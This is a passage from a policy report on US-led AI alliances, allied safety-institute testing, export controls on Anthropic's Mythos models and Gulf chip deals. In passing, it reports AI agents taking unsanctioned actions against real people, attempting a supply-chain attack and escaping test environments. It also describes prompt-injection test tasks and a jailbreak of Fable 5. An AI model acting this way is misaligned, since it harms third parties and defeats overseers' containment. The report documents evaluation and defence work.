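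Part of the delay was procedural. EU member states did not authorise the Commission to negotiate until 11 November, and it did not get the authority to sign in time for the ceremony four days later, 凤凰网 reported. The rest came from several EU governments, which thought the definitions too vague and worried about their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). They wanted objective criteria because a term as broad as "critical infrastructure" might allow Washington to press them for new restrictions on almost any port or power company. They also remembered the Biden administration's tiered chip rule, which had treated some EU members worse than others.

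The two sides even disagreed about the name of the technology. The Americans wanted "Super Intelligence", while the Commission wanted it on record that the EU understood this to mean artificial intelligence. The final text has a footnote saying that for some participants the two terms mean the same. American negotiators evidently wanted the Europeans to join enough to adjust the text for them. But the footnote was an easy concession, and narrower definitions would be a harder one because they would reduce Washington's discretion.

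European signatures matter because the pact is meant to protect the AI industry's choke points, and its ten signatories do not yet include the governments responsible for two of the most important ones. Only four of the six dominant hardware suppliers on Zelikow and colleagues' list signed in San Francisco. The other two are Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes advanced lithography machines for printing circuits onto chips.

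### Money announced and money spent

On 26 March 2026, the State Department announced it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund. The fund would support critical minerals, manufacturing and infrastructure for the semiconductor supply chain, and the department hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. The department said it would work with Congress to allocate the money.

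Before a US department can spend money on a project like this, Congress must appropriate the funds and the department must commit them to a recipient through a grant or contract. The Treasury then pays. Bureaucracy Times searched public records in November but could not establish how much of the $250 million, if any, had passed any of these stages. A Senate committee used a document accompanying its 2027 spending plans to ask the department for a strategy covering Pax Silica, but the request is not law.

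Even if Congress provides the full amount, the fund will be small by the AI industry's standards. It would have paid for less than 4% of the hardware in Colossus, the leading AI computing system of early 2025. It could still help a mine or packaging plant that needed a first investor, which is closer to the fund's stated purpose.

The cargo project in Panama has got further. At the June summit, Helberg announced Pax Pass, a system to move valuable AI goods through Panama more quickly. NewKerala's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported that the summit's initiatives came with a US commitment of $50 million in foreign assistance. On 12 August, the State Department invited bids for what appears to be the same project, now called Silicon Highway. The system would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to assess their risk. Low-risk cargo would clear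 customs faster, leaving inspectors more time for the rest.

Bidders had eight days to apply. The department offered up to $50 million for the pilot in Panama and a possible expansion to other countries, although the public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0. The discrepancy may be a clerical error. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the award or that work had begun. The $50 million was the maximum for a possible grant, so reports that call it committed overstate what the department had done.

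If it works, the project could help with export controls as well as trade. These controls fail when chips go to an approved buyer on paper but to somebody else in practice, and a shipping record that is hard to forge would make this smuggling more difficult. But the record would end at the port, so it could not show who used the chips afterwards. The UAE has suggested a platform that would let Pax Silica members verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The members have not announced that they will build it.

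Other projects have less to do with AI policy. NewKerala describes the Foundry School, a workforce programme with Stanford University. Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) reports plans for an industrial hub in the Philippines as large as 3,000 football fields, which have already drawn mass protests. These projects might ease shortages of skills or manufacturing capacity, but neither would require participating governments to agree on how to develop or control advanced AI.

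### A working core or a trade initiative?

Supporters can point first to the membership. Even CEPA, which calls the group's design shaky, finds the list of founders impressive and notes that most of them are important to the supply chain, as Japan is in chemicals and optics. These governments already believe that AI matters, and several could stop a chip factory by withholding what their countries make. If the United States ever wanted help enforcing limits on AI, it would need many of the same countries.

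The group's pace is also a strength. In eleven months, the founders went from a general declaration to agreeing on what they want to protect and on a plan for groups to work on it. Helberg called the initiative "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", and at the San Francisco meeting this approach let ten governments go ahead without waiting for all 25. Zelikow and colleagues had wanted something similar in 2024, with a small group doing the most sensitive work inside wider ones. Bean acknowledges the main criticisms of Pax Silica but still regards it as the best-placed grouping of its kind.

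He lists the criticisms that the group is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership. The inconsistent membership is the best clue to the group's purpose. Kazakhstan is a member but Canada is not, although Canada belongs to the Five Eyes and attended the launch as a guest. A coalition meant for sharing dangerous test results would surely have invited Canada early. CEPA complains that the criteria for joining are unclear, but Washington presumably chooses partners for their minerals, factories, ports and money. Those are sensible criteria for a supply-chain group, but they do little to identify governments that could test a frontier model or keep its weights safe.

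The agenda is mostly economic. An under secretary for economic affairs runs the initiative, its planned funds are for minerals, manufacturing and shipping, and four of the five proposed working groups deal with growth, adoption or trade. The initiative's rapid expansion is also weaker evidence of commitment than it appears, because signing has required so little of the members. When the San Francisco text included broad definitions that might later justify new restrictions, the Europeans asked for more time.

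On the present evidence, Pax Silica is a trade and economic-security initiative, though its proposed group on security and resilience is one possible route to joint safeguards. It is loosely a coalition, since its members discuss and partly coordinate their policies, but it does not yet pass the strict test for supply-chain cooperation. The San Francisco signatories came close, and would pass if they adopted a common list of technologies and a date by which each of them must control exports of everything on it. Separate deals between Washington and individual members, particularly in the Gulf, may contain firmer duties.

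Joint safeguards would require commitments such as a shared safety test or security rule, and Pax Silica has neither. Its members have not proposed a jointly funded training run or publicly discussed who would control the resulting model. The Pax Silica Fund could not easily become a shared AI programme, because its managers would be choosing mines and factories to invest in, and such a programme would need people who could decide when a model was safe to release.

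## Do the US and its partners share any safeguards?

The United States and its partners share methods for testing AI and some warnings about danger, and American and British testers sometimes examine a model together. But no published agreement requires any two of these governments to act on the same finding, so they do not yet have a joint safeguard in the strict sense. Each government still decides for itself what to do about a dangerous model, and the United States made the most important decisions in 2026.

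### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They hoped to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Six of the ten later signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration, so those six would be the obvious core of a group that wanted to combine testing with security rules.

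In December 2025, the network's members removed "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain's role as coordinator. The network had always done technical work, so its daily work changed less than its name, but its ambitions narrowed. As a safety network, it might eventually have recommended limits on models, whereas now it can fulfil its purpose by publishing a good method of measurement. The narrower purpose may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in.

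The members have run at least three joint testing exercises. In 2024 the United States helped lead the first, which used Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the third, published in July 2025, and the United States does not appear among its participants, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry.

The third exercise tested AI agents, with one strand on cyberattacks and another on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For the second strand, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the institutes took 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others gave it an innocent job but hid an instruction in a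 file, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. Singapore ran the tasks on two unnamed models, a larger closed-weight one and a smaller open-weight one. People from the participating institutes then marked each result as a pass or a fail. Two other models marked the same results, as a test of whether software could do the marking.

The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best scores were around 99%. The new scores make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or misusing a tool. The automatic markers disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the marker and the language, and were usually more lenient.

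Seah and colleagues treat these numbers as secondary because the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents. That was a sensible aim for a new field, but a regulator could hardly act on a bad score for a model that the testers would not name.

The network finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the guidance as advice for independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and bringing out everything a model can do. The guidance builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, so the United States still influences the shared methods even when it does not take part in a test. Alongside the guidance, the French institute advised evaluators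 with limited resources to ask first what decision their work would inform. The network's members have no good answer for their own tests, because they have not promised to base any decisions on them.

### How a joint test works

The American and British institutes cooperate more closely with each other. Their 2024 agreement on joint testing also lets them share research, staff and access to models, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. Later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they jointly examined Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI, the American institute, had assessed Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking in its own name, so the joint work has since grown a little.

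The testers first need access to the model. American developers generally give it voluntarily. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 under which the companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Such versions let the testers measure what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. They had less freedom with Kimi K3 because the way it was hosted restricted them to a selection of cyber tests, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

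They then choose the tasks and set a budget. One test for Kimi K3 was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The other was a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model had ten attempts at the network, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

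On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack. The strongest American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5, and the best earlier open-weight model reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

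One success in the simulated network suggests that Kimi K3, which anyone will soon be able to download, could attack a small, poorly protected company by itself once someone had given it a way in. The network had no defenders, so the result does not mean that the model could break into a well-run bank.

The joint part of the test ends once the testers have agreed on the result, and somebody then has to decide what to do about it. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot went ahead with the release, TechInformed reported, and neither institute had the authority to stop it. If the model had been American, Washington could have tried to hold it back through export law, but Britain could not have required Washington to do so.

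### Who received the restricted models

Anthropic's Mythos models further strain relations with partners because they are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a scheme to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic soon planned to include British banks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reported that the White House opposed wider civilian access that spring.

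On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing once they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. A partial list of countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* attributes to the Financial Times, includes Canada, Switzerland and New Zealand. None of the three appeared on the lists of Pax Silica members later that month. Anthropic evidently chose organisations for the importance of their software, and membership of the American grouping had little influence on the choice.

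Until 12 June, Anthropic chose the recipients and the government influenced its choice. The Commerce Department took over that day with an export-control order that barred foreigners from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted Glasswing partners. The EU negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that even parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5 that month.

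The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

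US organizations regained access first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted. These were more than 100 companies and institutions, all from the United States, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the day after the controls ended. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over foreign partners' access to Mythos 5, and that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again. On 1 July, the European Commission was still asking for Mythos and using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber instead.

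Helberg defended the caution at Pax Silica's June summit. According to The National, he said the government had carefully managed the release of the most advanced models so that "friends and partners" would not "get attacked or compromised in unintended ways". This argument has some force, because a foreign partner with weak security could let a dangerous model leak, and a few weeks' delay gives officials time to check the safeguards.

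But the delay also left allied defenders without a tool that Glasswing partners had already used to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. If Mythos 5 made American companies safer when trusted users had it, it could have done the same for a Japanese power company or a German hospital group. Chatham House adds that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. Helberg's reasoning supports strict conditions on access more than a nationality test. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, made a similar request, telling Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process so that everyone applied similar standards.

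Britain's institute did get to test Mythos 5. It later disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The US could reasonably ask how its partners contain the models they test, but it would have to ask the same of American companies, whose models also got out of test environments that summer. A common standard for these environments would be a good first joint safeguard, since every government that tests models needs one.

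### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the problem from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

The British evidently received enough detail to form a view. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and separate from a theoretical attack on next-generation encryption that Anthropic had published that week. He would not identify the algorithms, and said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026)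 reported that the prime minister's office also endorsed the American assessment.

So Washington was willing to trust an ally with a very sensitive finding about AI, six months after cutting allies off from Mythos. But it had more to lose by withholding this finding, because an ally with broken encryption endangers American secrets too. Britain is also the easiest ally to tell, because the two countries have shared signals intelligence since the 1940s. The briefing is therefore weak evidence of how the United States would treat Germany or South Korea.

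The two governments also responded differently. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, although Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional. Both positions may be reasonable, since the NSA was addressing a narrower group. But each government set its own timetable, and nothing required them to agree.

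### What the UN and the G7 offer

A UN scientific panel gives governments a shared assessment of AI's risks and effects, and they can discuss it in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Kratsios attacked in New Delhi. The first dialogue, in July 2026, was due to feature a new scientific report on the state of AI, according to Chatham House. Neither body can test an unreleased model or order a government to do anything. In February 2026, the United States nevertheless voted against appointing the panel's members.

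Chatham House argues that the world needs at least minimal governance for shared risks, such as monitoring, technical "kill switches" and emergency channels between governments. It concedes that this cannot work without the United States and its companies. The American objection to global governance makes some sense against a body with power over a model's release, but it is much weaker against a UN scientific report, which constrains nobody. Still, the United States gives up little by staying out of the report, because it already has CAISI and the best models to test. Countries without an institute like CAISI have much more to gain from it.

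The G7 is a smaller group and may offer something more valuable, which is access to the most advanced AI. In June 2026 its members discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for such access. Chatham House describes attempts to renegotiate the scheme, but no agreement, and warns that the scheme would increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. The idea suits a US administration that prefers to deal with chosen partners, but membership would guarantee very little as long as the Commerce Department can withdraw access when it sees fit.

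The scheme would mainly share a product. It could become a joint safeguard if the members set common conditions, such as requiring every recipient to pass the same security inspection and agreeing that they would all suspend access after a serious theft.

### Shared, parallel and missing safeguards

The partners mostly share knowledge, through the network's guidance, occasional British-American tests and, at least for Britain, classified warnings. This helps governments make better decisions, but each is still free to ignore the others.

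Most working safeguards are national and run in parallel. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's separate agreements with the American and British institutes. Britain's institute has published its own tests of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 2026 it made cooperation agreements with Australia and Germany. The company audits under the White House Accord are an American arrangement. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and compute for testing. It did not extend these promises to allied governments, though it hoped the promises might become a template for global coordination.

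Because testers in different countries use similar methods, they may well reach the same conclusion about a model. But each depends on the access it can negotiate with the developer. An allied institute has no right to see an American model before release, and could suddenly lose access if Commerce issued another order like the one in June.

Anthropic points out that there is also no agreed threshold for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should intervene. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Companies may therefore settle on a scale before governments do. Governments could adopt that scale and negotiate how to respond to the highest scores, for example in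 Pax Silica's proposed working group on security.

The US and its partners should be able to agree on a common scale fairly easily, because it requires no new law and leaves each government free to make its own decisions. Agreeing to be bound by it would be much harder, because the administration would have to let a British or Japanese finding delay an American product. It has not yet given even its own testers the power to delay one.

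## What do the Gulf states contribute, and on what terms?

The United States has made its most specific AI agreements with three Gulf monarchies: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. They offer energy, land and money in return for American chips under American supervision. These deals come closer to real supply-chain cooperation than anything in Pax Silica, because each side takes on verifiable duties. But each state deals with the United States separately, and many of the security details are unpublished.

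| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment promised | $1.4 trillion in the US | Almost $1 trillion in the US | Part of a $1.2 trillion economic partnership |
| Planned capacity at home | 5 GW campus | More than 6 GW | No published total |
| Position in early December 2026 | First 200 MW of the campus built, not yet in service | Some AMD systems in service | Small sites |
| Chips allowed | Up to 35,000 for G42 in 2025; no licence for approved users since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 for Humain in 2025 | Up to 300,000 through 2028 |
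| Chips delivered | No public count | No public count | No confirmed sale under the deal |

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE began first, during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership framework, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

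A preliminary agreement that month envisaged 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Washington was slower to issue the licences. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that in October 2025 it approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle. On 19 November the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of its planned share for one year.

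Commerce went much further in July 2026. Its new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The rule also moved the UAE into an export group of mostly NATO members and other allies. Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in the group that does not belong to the multilateral export-control regimes.

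Construction is well behind the permissions. In early December 2026, the campus's first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were finished and entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. That is 4% of the planned capacity, nineteen months after the announcement. The same developer is about to deliver a 100-megawatt centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

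### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has slightly larger plans than the UAE and less favourable terms. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, intends to build more than 6 gigawatts of data centres, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025, the two governments signed a memorandum on AI, and he raised an earlier investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. On 19 November Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The same day the US Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000, or 6% of that number, according to Hancock's *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026). Saudi Arabia was not promoted alongside the UAE in July, so Humain still depends on licences.

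Some Saudi capacity is already in use. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that systems using AMD's chips were serving Humain's customers. In October, Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, with the first phase due before the end of the year. Fifty megawatts of the programme's capacity is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Elon Musk has also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain for xAI.

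Humain will find it difficult to pay for 6 gigawatts, which would cost about $180 billion at Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt. Aramco, the state oil company, has just bought 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 2026), which values the whole company at a little over $5 billion. Humain will need foreign lenders or large customers who pay in advance, and both will want assurance that the chips will arrive.

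### Qatar

Qatar was the last to reach a deal and has the largest gap between the number of chips it is allowed and its capacity to use them. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, more than eight times what it had allowed either G42 or Humain a year earlier. Qai, the national AI company, may have 100,000 of them, and data centres that American companies operate in Qatar may have the other 200,000 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

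Qatar's data centres are still far too small for 300,000 AI chips. If Humain's 27,000 chips use all of its 84 megawatts, 300,000 similar chips would need more than 900. Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal* describes a 3.6-megawatt contract as an expansion of the country's digital infrastructure. iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a software firm's review of the published figures, found no confirmed sale of the chips by 7 December.

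Qatar's Qai has a $20 billion partnership with the investment firm Brookfield, but some of that money will go to England, where the venture will fund a data centre of more than 1 gigawatt at Drax Power Station, according to MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026). The $1.2 trillion partnership Trump announced with Qatar in May 2025 is better read as a goal than as a spending plan, since Qatar's whole economy produces a little over $200 billion a year.

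### How the security conditions work

The simplest safeguard is to have an American company run the site. Two thirds of Qatar's allowance depends on that, and the UAE's first approvals did too. An American operator answers to American courts and could lose a large business at home if it breaks the rules.

The conditions also restrict who may receive the chips. Exporters can ship them to the UAE without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes the Emirati armed forces, but state-owned companies and government contractors need their own approval. The commerce secretary decides on that approval within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

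Renting makes this harder to police, because a Chinese company could use chips in Doha over the internet without importing them. The Qatar deal therefore has rules on remote access and requires operators to know their customers. A wider Commerce rule of November 2026 requires data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns each customer, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It also imposes new licence requirements on five countries where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. None is in the Gulf, but one is Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica. Washington evidently gives more weight to a good bilateral deal than to membership of Pax Silica.

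To detect diversion, the United States keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and G42 has built a "Regulated Technology Environment". These data-centre controls draw on American government standards, including NIST SP 800-53, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. In February 2026 G42 proposed adding a "common operating picture", the chip-tracking platform that the UAE has suggested for Pax Silica. It would update continuously, so American officials should be able to see if someone moved a rack of chips or gave an unapproved user access to it, without waiting for the next audit.

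It is unclear how much of this works yet. Helberg told Congress in February that G42 had agreed to build the system, but in late March the two governments still described it as something G42 and its partners were "exploring", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE US partnerships* implies that American partners already have this view. Even a finished system would show a Chinese customer who rented through a respectable front company as an authorised user. Only a good check of the customer's ownership would catch that.

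The UAE has also accepted conditions that it cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has promised that the company will match in the United States what it builds in the UAE.

TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes the series of concessions G42 has made under "trust but verify". In 2024 the company removed its Huawei equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, took a board seat and gained audit rights. G42 then let Washington monitor its data centres. The July rule ended the need for licences, but for G42 and Core42 that exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or win approval again. Bloomberg reported that G42's executives have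 held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American firms.

American ownership would make enforcement much easier, but it would also make the UAE a poor model for other partners, since Japan and France seem unlikely to sell a national AI company to keep their supply of chips.

### What the war with Iran changed

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its location, near an air base that hosts American troops.

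The UAE is revising its plans, according to six people cited by The Straits Times. The first phase will go ahead with some protection against air attack, but the remaining 4 gigawatts will probably be spread across the country, with some of it underground or inside mountains. The designers are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Nobody has published the added cost, but fortification will offset some of the savings from cheap power, which is a large part of the Gulf's appeal.

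Splitting the campus across several sites would make it harder to destroy, but also harder to guard against theft, because each site would need protection. Several medium-sized centres can serve users well, but a very large training run is easier with all the chips close together.

The damage to investment is harder to measure. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens. Yet the Saudi and Emirati projects have continued, and the war improved the UAE's position in Washington. The July rule cites the UAE's "key role" in the American operation as one reason for giving it better treatment.

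### Energy, money and the Chinese alternative

A coalition building advanced AI would need a great deal of electricity, and the Gulf states can plan gigawatts of capacity without long fights over land and permits. So far, though, most of that capacity is still only planned. The 200 megawatts now entering commissioning in Abu Dhabi would help an American developer but wouldn't change what it could build. After the attacks on Amazon, a cautious developer would also keep its most important work outside the Gulf.

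The Gulf states' money is more flexible, because it can pay for data centres in Texas as easily as in Abu Dhabi. The UAE says it is ahead of schedule on its $1.4 trillion pledge. These totals cover all sectors, though, and nobody has said how much will go to AI. American companies have also raised enormous sums without Gulf governments as partners. A shared programme that depended on money from Congress or European treasuries would have more use for a rich member.

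Supporters also argue that if Washington refuses to supply the Gulf, Beijing will. China would struggle to supply AI chips soon, because Huawei makes so few. The argument is stronger for other technology, since a Gulf ministry could run a Chinese open-weight model in a data centre with Chinese networking equipment. G42 had ties of this kind to China and gave them up in return for American chips, which is a solid gain if it lasts.

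### Leakage, concentrated power and authoritarian partners

G42's past is the main reason to worry about leakage. According to Financial Times reporting summarised in Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), a 2022 American intelligence assessment held that the company had passed technology to Huawei that China then used to improve two air-to-air missiles. G42 calls the allegation "false and defamatory". If it is true, better chip tracking would not have prevented the transfer, since engineers can pass on knowledge without moving hardware.

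Defenders of the deals can answer that Washington now openly approves chip sales to China. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports far more chips than the 70,000 that G42 and Humain could buy under their first licences. The comparison is not quite fair, because the GB300s licensed for the Gulf are much better than the H200s approved for China. But the sales to China do weaken the case for refusing all chip sales to the Gulf over a possible leak from Abu Dhabi.

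The second objection concerns who controls the Emirati side. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, controls the investment firm MGX and runs the UAE's national security. A company linked to him bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, four days before Trump took office. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE* lists ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the chip licences, and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected that suggestion in Congress, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. The report is partisan, and the order of events does not prove a bargain. But other governments cannot tell which of the UAE's terms reflect its security and which reflect its connections, so the terms are a bad precedent for a coalition with common rules.

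The broadest objection is that a project meant to restrain powerful AI should not strengthen hereditary rulers whom voters cannot remove. The Senate Democrats note that Peng Xiao once ran an app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. They also cite evidence that the UAE armed a militia in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies. The Emirati armed forces can now get advanced chips without a licence, subject only to general American rules on forbidden uses.

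The UAE's ambassador in Washington replies that his country has been "one of the most steadfast US allies" through six administrations (Al Otaiba (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*). A better argument for including the Gulf states is that limits on AI need to cover the places where the compute is. If the Gulf ends up with several gigawatts of compute, leaving it outside a system of joint safeguards would create an obvious place to do work that the members had restricted.

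That reply justifies inspecting Gulf data centres and binding their owners to common rules, but not giving Gulf rulers a vote on what a frontier model should be allowed to do. The published proposals for a shared programme leave the Gulf states out of the founding members. A coalition can regulate the data centres without giving Gulf rulers a vote, although states that pay for the buildings may not accept that arrangement for long.

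### Does hosting compute give a say over the models?

Hosting American AI models has so far given the Gulf states very little control over them. When an American company runs its model in Abu Dhabi, it keeps the weights and decides how to train the model, whom to serve and when to withdraw it. The host can apply its own laws on its territory, and The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026) reports that Emirati officials told the group in March that they meant to preserve their country's sovereign decisions. But local law could not have kept Anthropic's models running during the June export order.

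A host state has some power to obstruct. It could cut the electricity, delay permits or, in an extreme case, seize a building that holds a copy of a model's weights. Using that power once would probably end the host's supply of chips, so the power is mainly useful as a quiet threat. That power will grow if American developers come to depend on Gulf sites, and it also gives those developers a reason to keep their best models in the United States.

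G42 and Humain can have more influence over models they train themselves on chips they own. G42 may lose some of that independence if it has to become an American company to keep buying chips. The UAE could instead bargain for a guarantee that the models its ministries rely on will keep running during an American export order. In UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI acceleration working group deepens ironclad partnership*, Washington calls its commitment "ironclad". That commitment is to continued access to chips, on condition of good security, and does not mention access to models.

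## Will allies accept US leadership on AI?

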